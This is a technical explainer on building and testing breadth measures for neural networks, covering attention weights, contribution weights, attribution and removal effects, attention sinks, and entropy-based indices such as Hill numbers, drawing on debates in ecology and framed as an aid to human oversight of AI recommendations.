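# How to build and test a measure of how widely a neural network attends

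## What attention weights, attributions and diversity indices are

A breadth measure is a number that summarizes how widely a neural network draws on its input. A language model that answers a question about a 300-sentence contract may base its answer on two of those sentences or on most of them, and you often can't tell which from the answer. Researchers therefore estimate how much each part of the input counted and combine the estimates into one number, most often the Shannon entropy. Ecologists have used the same formula since the 1950s to describe how many species live in a place and how evenly individuals are divided among them, and they spent decades arguing over whether it measures what they wanted to know. Much of that argument also applies to neural networks, because both fields use the formula to describe how a total is divided among categories.

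### Attention weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions in the text. For example, a head can add information about a noun to the vector for an "it" that refers to that noun.

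A head first computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it may attend to, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. This gives one score per token. The head divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key, to keep them from growing too large. It then applies the softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. This gives each token an attention weight between 0 and 1. Finally, the head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on.

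Take the four-token input "The cat sat down", with invented scores. Suppose that a head working on "down" arrives at scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 for the four tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 13.83, so the weights are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. With similar made-up scores for the other tokens, the head's full set of weights looks like this:

| Current token | The | cat | sat | down |
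|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| cat | 0.73 | 0.27 | – | – |
| sat | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | – |
| down | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The dashes mark tokens that come later in the text. A model that generates text one token at a time must not attend to these, so the head sets their scores to minus infinity and the softmax turns those scores into weights of zero.

Each row sums to one, whatever the scores were. This complicates measuring breadth, because a head must assign a full unit of weight even when nothing in the text is useful to it. In trained models, much of that weight often lands on the first token, which then acts as an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of weight while carrying little meaning. ("The", with its 0.53, could be one.) The softmax also never gives a weight of exactly zero to a token the head may look at, so counting the tokens that receive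 some weight only gives the length of the text.

The original transformer's decoder, the half that writes the translation, has six layers with eight heads each, so each token has 48 rows of weights over the text written so far. From the second layer on, the vector at each position is already a mixture of several tokens.

### Attribution scores

Attention weights describe one operation inside the network. An attribution score expresses how much a part of the input (or, in some methods, a training example) contributed to a particular output. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on models that read forms, receipts and other documents, and sorts most of the methods into two families. Perturbation methods change the input and measure the effect on the output, for example by blanking out a word, running the model again and recording how far its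 confidence fell. Backpropagation methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, a popular backpropagation method, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. It then multiplies the average for each input number by how much that number changed from the baseline.

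Attribution scores can be negative, so they are not yet shares. The common way to convert them is to divide the absolute value of each score by the sum of all the absolute values. In an invented example, a model rates film reviews, and an attribution method scores the words in "not a good film" as −1.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The absolute values add up to 2, so the shares are 0.60, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.15. These shares no longer show that "not" and "good" pushed the rating in opposite directions.

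### Richness, evenness and effective numbers

Two meadows, also invented, have 100 plants each. In the first, four species have 25 plants apiece. In the second, one species has 70 plants and three others have 10 each. Ecologists call the number of species "richness", and it is four in both meadows. The meadows differ in "evenness", which is how equally the plants are divided among the species present.

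Shannon entropy responds to richness and evenness together. Multiply each share *p* by its natural logarithm, add up the products and reverse the sign:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₛ ln pₛ)

The even meadow has an entropy of 1.39 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and the lopsided one has 0.94. A meadow with a single species would have zero. For a fixed number of species, entropy is highest when all of them are equally common.

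An entropy of 0.94 nats for a meadow is hard to interpret, and the scale invites mistakes. In *Entropy and diversity* (2006), the ecologist Lou Jost compared a community of eight equally common species with one of sixteen. The second is twice as diverse in almost any biological context, but its base-two entropy is 4, compared with 3 for the first. Entropy measures uncertainty. In base two, it is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the species of a randomly picked individual, and doubling the number of equally common species adds only one question.

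Jost's remedy is to convert the entropy H into the number of equally common species that would produce it, called the effective number of species. Since S equally common species have an entropy of ln S, this number is *e* to the power of H. It is 4 for the even meadow and 2.6 for the lopsided one. The same conversion works on the invented language examples. The row of weights for "down" has an entropy of 1.16, or effectively 3.2 tokens out of four. The film review has an entropy of 1.06, or effectively 2.9 words.

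### The measures researchers use on networks

Attention entropy is the formula above, applied to a row of attention weights. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, compute it for image models, where the tokens are 64 square patches of a picture. They drop an extra token that has no place in the picture, rescale the remaining weights so that each row again sums to one, and average the entropy over all 64 rows. They then divide by ln 64, the maximum, to put every head on a scale from about 0 to 1. They also report the average distance over which a head attends, because a head that puts all its weight on one patch has an entropy of zero whether that patch is adjacent or in the opposite corner. On all three of their datasets, a modern training recipe made the heads in early layers both more local and more concentrated.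 They use entropy only to describe what the heads do, while other researchers make the much stronger claim that it is a warning sign of hallucination.

Entropy has a different history for attribution scores. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) proposed three criteria for choosing among attribution methods. An explanation should barely change when the input barely changes, match what the model relies on, and have low complexity. They defined complexity as the entropy of each feature's share of the total of the absolute scores, so it is lowest when one feature has the whole total and highest when all features have equal shares. They wanted low complexity because people cannot process much information at once, and they acknowledged that an evenly spread explanation might be faithful to the model but too hard to understand.

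In the same year, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, used the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality. For shares, it is the sum of the absolute differences between every share and every other, counting each pair twice, divided by twice the number of categories. It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one category among very many holds everything. The film review has a Gini index of 0.425. The "Gini–Simpson index" used in ecology is a different quantity. Chalasani and colleagues also had in mind readers such as a customer who wants to know in simple terms why a loan was refused. They found that adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to fool it, raised the average Gini index by 0.08 on a standard image dataset and by 0.17 on a spam dataset, while accuracy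 fell by less than one percent in both.

Both scores are still in use. Saifullah and colleagues include them among their 17 evaluation metrics and treat lower entropy and higher sparseness as better. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) adopted the entropy score in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* for models that check facts and judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps it, again on the grounds that explanations need to be easy to understand.

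It makes sense to keep explanations short when they are written for people, but a breadth measure needs an accurate account of what the model drew on, however long. A method that leaves out fifty small contributions improves the explanation for readers but makes it less suitable for measuring breadth.

Bhatt and colleagues built algorithms that merge several attribution methods into a single explanation whose entropy is no higher than that of any method merged. That entropy therefore largely reflects the algorithm rather than the model's breadth. To compare explanations of different kinds, Sun and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked pieces of each explanation and recomputed the shares among those. Suppose that ten words in a text hold 5% of the attribution each and a hundred others hold 0.5% each. The effective number is about 63 over all the words but exactly 10 over the top ten, because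 the second calculation leaves out the hundred words that hold half the attribution.

A good part of the entropy in an attribution can also come from the method used to compute it. In *DocXEval*, LIME ranked among the best methods on the complexity metrics and KernelSHAP ranked far behind all the others, even though both explained the same predictions by the same networks. The two methods are also similar, since both perturb the input many times and fit a simple model to the outputs. A breadth figure therefore means little unless its author states which method produced it.

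The entropy score may not even be a good measure of readability. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties that researchers ask of explanations, calls the score computationally convenient but warns that it may not match how people think of complexity. The review also describes an alternative definition by Nguyen and Martínez, which is the smallest number of important features one must keep for the model's expected loss to stay within a set tolerance. This definition at least ties the number to the model's behaviour, unlike the entropy of a list of scores.

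### How ecologists argued it out

Ecologists also had many indices. Statisticians and biologists proposed one in 1943, others borrowed from information theory in the 1950s, and by 1970 the literature held dozens. In *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971), Stuart Hurlbert argued that the term had come to mean so many things that it conveyed nothing beyond "something to do with community structure". Some authors used "diversity" for richness alone, and others used it for richness and evenness combined. Nobody had explained what a number of bits per individual meant for the organisms themselves. Since diversity had no agreed definition, there was no objective way to decide how to weight richness relative to evenness.

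Two respectable diversity indices can rank the same communities in opposite order. In one hypothetical forest, six tree species are equally common. In another, a single species makes up half the trees and fifty rare species make up 1% each. Shannon entropy is higher for the second forest (2.65 against 1.79), but the probability that two trees picked at random belong to different species is higher for the first (83% against 74.5%). Hurlbert recommended no longer asking which community is more diverse and instead using quantities with a plain biological meaning, such as that probability or the number of species expected in a sample of a given size.

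Hurlbert also separated a species' share from its importance. The fungus behind chestnut blight had very low productivity in the forests of the eastern United States, yet it had a major influence on them. He proposed to define a species' importance by adding up how much each species' productivity would change if that species were removed. The experiments on neural networks described later use the same idea, with words or documents in place of species.

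Two years later, Hill (1973) offered a way out of the dispute in *Diversity and Evenness*. The paper showed that richness, Shannon entropy and Simpson's index (the probability that two random individuals belong to the *same* species) can all be converted to effective numbers of species, which differ only in how much they include rarer species. One formula produces them all, with a single setting, the order q, that controls this weighting. The results for the two forests then no longer conflict. The second forest has a higher effective number of species if rare ones count for much and a lower one if they count for little, and an author can state which is meant. Hurlbert had already used the same conversion to turn his encounter probability into a number of species "in familiar units", but he did not generalize it.

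Acceptance took much longer, and Jost was still arguing for effective numbers in 2006. He used data on 11,696 fruit-feeding butterflies from the canopy and understorey of a South American rain forest. The average species was more than thirty times as common in one layer as in the other, yet a standard similarity measure calculated from a raw index gave a similarity of 95%. With effective numbers, the similarity was 59%, on a scale where 50% means the two communities have no species in common.

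Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, describe a growing consensus in ecology around Hill numbers. But ecologists still widely use richness, the Shannon index and the Simpson index despite decades of valid critiques, according to the abstract of *A conceptual guide to measuring species diversity*. Ricotta (2024), in *Hill numbers everywhere*, treats diversity as a generic notion that covers many distinct measures. Most of the older indices rise less with each added species than with the one before, which Ricotta calls only a "supposed drawback". That is fair if the index is meant to measure uncertainty, but it helps little if readers will take the number for a count.

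Language researchers seem to be about where ecologists were in 1971. Estève and colleagues examined 188 papers that quantify diversity in texts, datasets or systems and found roughly 80 measures under more than 100 names. Authors rarely justified their choice of measure, and some used the same name for different measures.

### What oversight would want from the number

Suppose a company has an AI system review a 40-section incident file and recommend whether to restart a plant. The person who has to sign off reads a confidently worded two-page recommendation. It would help them to be warned if the model did not use most of the file.

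An effective number suits this purpose, at least in form. "Effectively 3 of 40 sections" is something a person can act on. The same finding as raw entropy is 1.10 nats, which means nothing to a plant manager. Divided by its maximum, as in the image study above, it becomes 0.30, and that is arguably worse, since anyone would take 0.30 to mean 30% of the file, or twelve sections. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any file of that length.)

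The overseer would still need something to compare the 3 with. If the question was about one valve, a careful engineer might consult only three sections, and an alarm would be false. A high figure can mislead more badly, because the overseer may find it reassuring. Attention can be spread thinly over all forty sections while the recommendation depends on a single paragraph, so that deleting the rest would change nothing. As with the chestnut fungus, a sentence with a tiny share of the attention, such as a note that a sensor was out of order, can also decide the whole outcome.

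## Choosing the quantity whose spread is measured

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on what they are shares of or which token has which share. A breadth figure computed on the wrong quantity therefore looks just as exact as one computed on the right quantity. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly notes that, for image models, measures of concentration use only the values of the attribution scores, so they don't show where in the picture the attribution lies.

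An effective number of positions computed from attention weights can give little weight to the positions that most affect the output. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a transformer trained on a number-theory problem, with a sequence of numbers as input. Several of its heads concentrate on early prime-numbered positions, above all 11 and 13. The paper also measures each position's effect on the output by patching, which means replacing the model's internal values at that position with values from another run. Position 31 has the largest effect, although its attention weight is below 0.01, and position 11 isn't in the top ten.

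The five main candidates for the quantity are the attention weight, the attention weight times the length of the value vector, the contribution weight, an attribution score, and the measured effect of removing part of the input. The later candidates generally take more compute and come closer to what an overseer wants to know.

### Attention weights

An attention weight measures how much of a token's value vector one head uses, relative to the other tokens. Measuring it needs almost no extra computation because the model already computes it, though fast implementations don't store the full table of weights, so you may have to recompute it. The weight doesn't reflect what the value vector contains or what later layers do with it.

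Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's output. That year, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Jain and Wallace found attention patterns that differed dramatically from the learned ones but produced identical predictions. Serrano and Smith reported, also in 2019, that removing high-attention tokens often had little effect, while removing low-attention tokens was sometimes catastrophic. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that findings like Jain and Wallace's do not fully rule out an explanatory role for attention. They had a point, since a model may rely on its learned attention pattern even if a different pattern would produce the same prediction. Most of these early experiments also used classifiers, which assign a label to a text, rather than models that generate text.

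The argument has since moved to interventions. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased small language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. An earlier hypothesis holds that these tokens carry context forward. Two of the four models got no better at using context, a third showed preliminary signs of getting worse, and the effects on the fourth roughly cancelled out. The evidence is thin. The largest model had about three billion parameters, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while they looked for benefits at 40 to 90.

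*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) tests whether attention weights can predict the effect of deleting part of the input. A plain average over all heads did quite poorly on one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. When the researchers instead learned from experiments how much to rely on each head, the predictions were about as good as those of methods that run many deletions for every new text. So attention weights do contain usable information about what a model relies on, but a raw average over heads may not reveal it.

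### From attention weight to contribution weight

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, so a large weight on a short vector adds little. One correction is to multiply each attention weight by the length (the norm) of the token's value vector. This takes no extra run of the model, and it solves much of the attention sink problem because sinks tend to have short value vectors. However, it ignores direction, so it counts two long vectors in full even when they point in opposite directions and cancel.

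Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction as well. Write *aⱼ* for the attention weight on token *j* and **v**ⱼ for its value vector, after the head's last matrix has mapped it back into the space of the model's main vectors. The head's output for the current token is the weighted sum

**o** = a₁**v**₁ + a₂**v**₂ + … + aₙ**v**ₙ

Take the dot product of both sides with **o**. The left side becomes the squared length of the output, |**o**|², and the right side becomes a sum with one term per token. Divide everything by |**o**|² and the terms sum to one. Each term is a contribution weight:

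cⱼ = aⱼ (**o** · **v**ⱼ) / |**o**|²

A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so this is the same as

cⱼ = aⱼ × (|**v**ⱼ| / |**o**|) × cos(**o**, **v**ⱼ)

or attention times relative norm times cosine. The result is positive if the token pushes in the direction of the output, negative if it pushes against it, and zero if it pushes sideways.

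In an invented example, a head has three tokens and vectors of two entries. The weighted vectors add up to an output of (1, 0).

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × vector | Weight × length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sink) | 0.6 | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.3, 0) | 0.30 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | (4, 1) | (1.2, 0.3) | 1.24 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (1, −3) | (0.1, −0.3) | 0.32 | 0.1 |

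The first token receives most of the attention, but the second token's contribution is larger than the whole output, and the first token's contribution partly cancels it.

The third token has a contribution weight of only 0.1, but without that token the output would be (0.9, 0.3), which points in a noticeably different direction. The "weight × length" column gives the distance the output would move if a token's term were removed, while the contribution weight gives only the part of that movement that lies along the output. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two tracks importance better.

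Contribution weights can compare each token's contribution with the output of its own head or with the combined output of all heads in the layer. Cunningham and Cirone used the second version for their tests, in which the weights sum to one over all heads and tokens. Both versions describe the output of one layer, which the model then adds to an existing vector, so a head can draw on many tokens and make almost no difference to the answer.

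### The deletion tests and the regressions

Cunningham and Cirone compared ranking tokens by attention weight, by weight times value length, by that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and by absolute contribution weight. For every layer and head, they scored each token by its average over all later positions. They then removed the highest-scoring tokens by zeroing their value vectors, one layer after another, so that damage in one layer carried over into the next. In a second run, they removed the lowest-scoring tokens instead. With a good ranking, the model should get much worse at predicting the text in the first run and hardly worse in the second.

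They tested this on four models of seven or eight billion parameters, using maths word problems. Contribution weights gave the best ranking in both runs, for every model and removal rate, and raw attention gave the worst. Taking direction into account made the largest single improvement. The methods ranked in nearly the same order on ordinary web text. On question-answering tests, one of the models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, kept its normal accuracy at higher removal rates when contribution weights were used to select which tokens to drop.

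This test supports only limited conclusions because it removes terms from the sum inside each layer, and contribution weights are built from those same terms. Deleting a paragraph from the prompt is a different operation, and closer to what an overseer would ask about.

The second is that Cunningham and Cirone did not allow the main tests to remove attention sinks. When they lifted this restriction, removing the tokens that attention ranked highest made the models collapse immediately. Under the test's rule, more damage means a better ranking, so this result favors attention. Cunningham and Cirone count it against attention because, they argue, sinks carry no meaning. This is reasonable if you want to know which words matter, but it is in some tension with their argument that sinks do important work in the model.

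They also measured how well attention can stand in for contribution. Using LLaMA-3.1-8B on web text, they fitted straight lines that predict a token's contribution weight from one or two of its three factors, which are attention, relative norm and cosine. Attention alone explained 5.5% of the variance over all tokens. With the first token excluded, attention explained 44.9% and attention times cosine explained 83.4%. For the first token alone, attention explained 7.9% and relative norm times cosine explained 72.5%. The product of all three factors would explain all the variance, because contribution is defined as that product. The regressions show that attention is a mediocre substitute for contribution for most tokens and a very poor one for the first token. The evidence that contribution is the right quantity to measure comes from the deletion tests, not from these regressions.

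### What attention sinks do to entropy

The same study reports the average entropy of each quantity with and without the first token. The figures below are for LLaMA-8B, and the effective numbers are calculated on the assumption that the entropies use natural logarithms.

| Quantity | Entropy with first token | Effective tokens | Entropy without first token | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
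| Attention weight | 1.21 | 3.4 | 2.61 | 13.6 |
| Weight × value length | 2.30 | 10.0 | 2.58 | 13.2 |
| Contribution weight (absolute) | 1.79 | 6.0 | 2.27 | 9.7 |

Leaving out one token makes attention look four times as broad. On average, that token receives 71% of the attention in this model. Its average contribution weight is only 0.14, so contribution entropy changes much less when it goes. (The paper prints identical first-token figures for its three-billion and eight-billion-parameter models, which may be a copying slip.)

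Including the first token also changes which quantity looks broader. Contribution is spread over 6.0 effective tokens and attention over 3.4 when you include it, but excluding it raises these to 9.7 and 13.6, so contribution becomes the more concentrated of the two. Cunningham and Cirone's conclusion that the value vectors concentrate the model's use of its input therefore holds only if you exclude the first token, which acts as an attention sink.

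The paper does not give the base of its logarithms, which affects how many tokens the attention figures correspond to. With base two, they would correspond to 2.3 and 6.1 tokens. The entropy of a whole row equals the entropy of the split between the first token and the other tokens, plus the other tokens' share of attention times the entropy among them. In LLaMA-1B, the smallest model tested, the first token gets 63.2% of the attention on average, and the entropy without it is 2.42. The formula predicts an overall entropy of about 1.55 with natural logarithms and 1.84 with base two. The reported value is 1.40, so natural logarithms fit better, though this isn't proof because averages over many heads don't obey the formula exactly.

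The effective numbers in the table are also geometric means, because the study averages entropies over heads, layers and positions, and raising *e* to an average entropy gives the geometric mean of the individual effective numbers. For instance, two heads with effective numbers of 2 and 50 have a geometric mean of 10 and an ordinary mean of 26. A value of 13.6 therefore doesn't mean that a typical head attends to about fourteen tokens.

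Sinks also complicate comparisons between models. Gated attention, for example, lets a head output close to nothing, so the head no longer has to place unused weight on a sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which a gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. A gated and an ungated model can therefore have very different raw attention entropies even if both use the text in the same way. The effect may depend on scale, because Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce it in models of about one million parameters.

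### Whether to leave sinks out

The most common explanation of sinks is that they let a head do nothing. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when nothing in the text is useful, the head puts its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for a task in which a head must act only when a trigger appears. No sink is needed if the softmax is replaced with a function that lets all weights be zero. The paper also points to a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to many tokens in code but concentrates on the first token in Wikipedia text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, credits this theory with explaining many separate observations, including why gates reduce sinks.

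Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks are more active than that. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector points slightly against those of the other tokens (average cosine about −0.2), while the others point slightly the same way as each other (about +0.2). The head's output is therefore smallest when the sink gets somewhat less than all of the attention, because the two sides then come closest to cancelling. They suggest that sinks cancel the drift that builds up from many tiny attention weights on irrelevant words. To test whether the opposition matters, they shrank the first token's value vector step by step towards zero in layers 2 to 30, and the model's predictions got steadily worse.

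That result contradicts the idea of a perfect "do nothing" sink, which *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves would need a value vector of exactly zero. It is compatible with a looser version in which the sink helps the head produce almost nothing, partly by cancelling the other tokens. The experiment also changed 29 layers at once, so some of the damage may come from putting the model in a state that never occurred in training.

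On both accounts, the model does not use the sink as a source of information. It therefore makes sense to leave sinks out of the categories, since a figure of "effectively 3.4 tokens" is no use to an overseer if one of those tokens is a start marker. But the sink's share of attention should then appear next to the breadth figure. Suppose that a head puts 0.98 of its attention on the sink and spreads the other 0.02 evenly over twenty words. Its effective number is 1.2 with the sink included. Without the sink, it is 20, the same as for a head that puts all its attention on those twenty words, even though the first head is nearly inactive.

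A script that always drops the first token can miss attention sinks at other positions. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) moved the start marker from the first position to the sixteenth. They counted a position as a sink in a given head if its average attention weight was above 0.3. In Llama-2-7B, the first position was still a sink in 92% of heads, and the sixteenth had become one in 76%. Some models, such as Qwen3-8B, have several sinks even when the marker isn't moved. A fixed threshold is also unreliable for finding sinks, because the average weight per token is higher in short texts, so ordinary tokens pass the threshold more easily.

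### Attribution scores for the whole answer

The quantities so far describe the inside of a layer, while attribution scores cover the whole path from input to output. The simplest scores use the gradient, which describes the effect of only tiny changes to the input. It can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change, such as removing a sentence.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on the original prompt and again with every token to be explained replaced by an end-of-text marker, recording the log-probability of the same fixed response each time. To divide the difference among the tokens, it works backwards through the network, replacing the gradient at each operation with the change in the operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. Where two inputs to an operation change together, it splits their joint effect equally. Each token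 gets a positive or negative score in nats, and the scores add up exactly to the measured difference, so you can meaningfully sum them over sentences or sections. The procedure takes two forward runs and one backward pass.

In tests on Qwen3-8B, a language model, this method beat six other attribution methods on most tasks. But it found a smaller share of the relevant evidence when the model had to draw on more places, which is a concern for anyone measuring breadth. When a question asked for two facts hidden in a long text, the 10% of tokens with the highest scores contained 67% of the relevant evidence, compared with only 14% when it asked for eight. The fixed limit of 10% may account for part of the drop, since eight facts take up more room than two.

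The scores also depend on which output quantity they are computed for. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) computed gradient attributions for the same output token's logit, probability and log-probability. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. An effective number could easily differ too, so anyone who reports one should state which quantity they used.

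### The measured effect of removal

The most direct approach is to remove part of the input and see how the output changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat this as the ground truth for attribution, counting a source as influential if removing it makes the response less likely. You can do this without knowing how the network works inside, as long as you can run it and read off the probability of the response.

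The main drawback is the amount of computation required. For the 300-sentence contract from the introduction, removing one sentence at a time takes 301 runs, including one with the full text. An alternative that needs fewer runs is to repeatedly remove a random half of the sentences and fit a linear model that predicts the probability of the response from which sentences remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 runs per text for this. Their own method learns how much weight to give each attention head, and training it takes about 64,000 runs. After that, each new text takes less than half the time of a single run, so a company that checks thousands of answers a day could quickly make up the training time.

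Removing one thing at a time also fails when the text repeats information. If the contract states a deadline in two places, deleting either sentence changes nothing, because the model can read the other. Both sentences score zero, although the answer depends entirely on them. Removing a random half of the text in each run works better, because some runs leave out both sentences. A model may also know a fact from its training, so removing the sentence that states it has little effect even if the model did read it.

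For oversight, the effect of removal is still the quantity to aim for, because the person signing off on the plant restart wants to know whether the recommendation would have been different without certain sections of the file. Quantities that take less compute can be used instead if someone has checked that they agree with the effect of removal on the same model and the same kind of text.

### Positive and negative scores

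Like attribution scores, contribution weights and removal effects can be negative, and researchers usually turn them into shares in the same way, by dropping the signs. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) uses this method to calculate an "effective number of contributing cues" for traffic scenes, and Cunningham and Cirone used it for the contribution entropies above.

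Measuring spread with the absolute values of signed scores counts passages that cancel each other as breadth. Suppose that three passages have scores of +1, +3 and −3. Their absolute shares are 0.14, 0.43 and 0.43, which gives an effective number of 2.7. But if the scores simply add up, the net effect comes from the first passage alone, because the other two cancel and deleting both would not change the output.

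Ignoring the cancelling pair would be just as wrong, because deleting only one of the two would change a lot. Computing a separate index for each sign keeps this information. The supporting passages have an effective number of 1.8 and scores that total 4, while the opposing side has one passage with a total of 3. In the film review from the introduction, the absolute scores gave an effective number of 2.9 words. Split by sign, the positive side has an effective number of 2.6 words, and the negative side has one word, "not", which outweighs all of them.

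Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, add a conflict score, which is twice the smaller total divided by the sum of both totals. It is 0 when everything points the same way and 1 when the two sides balance. For the three passages it is 0.86. They tested the score on models that predict from tables of data. On several datasets, it helped to identify wrong predictions even after accounting for the model's confidence and the entropy of its attributions. In some finance tasks the relationship was reversed, and confident predictions with little conflict were riskier. A high conflict score is therefore a warning sign only if someone has checked that higher conflict goes with more errors on the task in question.

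Another option is to keep only the positive scores, as *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) does with removal effects. The measure then shows only how many passages supported the response. If no removal makes the response less likely, no scores remain and there are no shares to measure.

It also matters whether you split the scores by sign before or after adding them up within each sentence. If you add first, a sentence with tokens at +3 and −3 sums to zero and drops out of the measure, whereas splitting first counts it on both the positive and negative sides.

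In some newer designs, even attention weights can be negative. *Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in two of them, 50% and 41% of the weights on the start marker were negative. In another, described in *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026), negative weights make up 45% of the total absolute weight, and the entropy of the absolute weights is higher than in the ordinary softmax version. The higher entropy could mean that the model uses more of its input or that more of its weights cancel, and you can't tell which from the entropy.

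### Layers that have no attention rows

Many recent models use ordinary attention in only a minority of their layers. The rest are linear or recurrent layers, which keep a memory of fixed size and update it with each token. These layers read from that memory instead of from each earlier token, so they have no row of weights whose entropy can be computed. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 linear layers out of 93 in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), 36 of the 48 attention layers are linear. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports ordinary attention in 15 of the 60 layers of the largest Qwen3.5 model, and in five layers of one version of Nemotron-H, which also has 45 recurrent layers.

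Attention entropy for Kimi K3 would thus cover about a quarter of the layers where tokens exchange information. Even in those layers it would be hard to interpret, because earlier linear layers may have mixed information from much of the preceding text into a token's vector before an ordinary layer attends to it. A head that puts all its weight on one token could therefore be using information from an entire chapter.

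*Differential Mamba* (2025) explains how to reconstruct something like attention rows for a recurrent layer by rewriting its update rule as a matrix that links every token to every earlier one. But the entries of this matrix need not be positive or sum to one, so the problems with signs come back. Attribution methods that follow the computation itself don't need such a matrix. Liang and colleagues applied theirs to Qwen3.5-9B, which mixes attention and recurrent layers. On questions that require several facts, the top-ranked sentences included all the supporting facts in 96% of cases, compared with 58% for the best earlier method they tested on that model. Removal also works on these models without adaptation.

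Kimi K3 also has a second kind of attention, in which a layer assigns weights to the outputs of earlier layers. These weights are no more reliable as a guide to importance. In a model with this design, *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) found that one source had less than half the average weight of another but five times its effect on the answer.

A company that tracks attention entropy over time could see the figure jump when it changes models, even if the new model used its documents exactly as the old one did. Rizwan and colleagues note that Moonshot's previous large model used ordinary attention in every layer. After an upgrade to Kimi K3, the figure would come from a quarter of the layers, and those layers have gates that tend to shrink the attention sink.

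## Choosing an index by the properties it must have

After choosing the quantity, you need a formula that turns a list of shares into one number. One sensible way to choose the formula is to start from the claims people will make using that number. If a safety team will report that a model's breadth "fell by half", the index should fall by half when the model uses half as many sources. Jost and González-Oreja, in *Midiendo la diversidad biológica*, similarly advise ecologists to use measures whose properties match the conclusions they want to draw.

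Researchers have listed the properties an index of breadth must have. Work in ecology and mathematics led to the Hill numbers, while a comparison in signal processing favored the Gini index. The two lists agree on most points but differ on whether breadth is a count or a fraction.

### The Hill formula

For shares p₁, p₂, …, pₛ, all above zero, the Hill number of order q is

D = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₛ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

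The outer exponent converts the sum back into a number of categories. If there are S equal shares of 1/S, the sum is S × (1/S)^q, which equals S^(1 − q). Raising that to the power 1/(1 − q) gives S, so equal shares give the plain count at every order q.

At order 0, every share in the sum becomes 1, and the result is richness. At order 2, the formula becomes one divided by the sum of the squared shares. At order 1, the exponent 1/(1 − q) would require dividing by zero, so we take a limit instead. When x = 1 − q is close to zero, the sum is close to 1 + xH, where H is the Shannon entropy in nats, and (1 + xH)^(1/x) approaches *e* to the power of H as x shrinks. So the effective number from the introduction is the Hill number of order 1. As q approaches infinity, the largest share outweighs all the others in the sum, and the result approaches one divided by the largest share.

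The invented row of attention weights for "down" (0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07) has Hill numbers of 4 at order 0, 3.2 at order 1, 2.7 at order 2 and 1.9 at order infinity. The Hill number never rises as the order q rises, because higher orders give small shares less influence.

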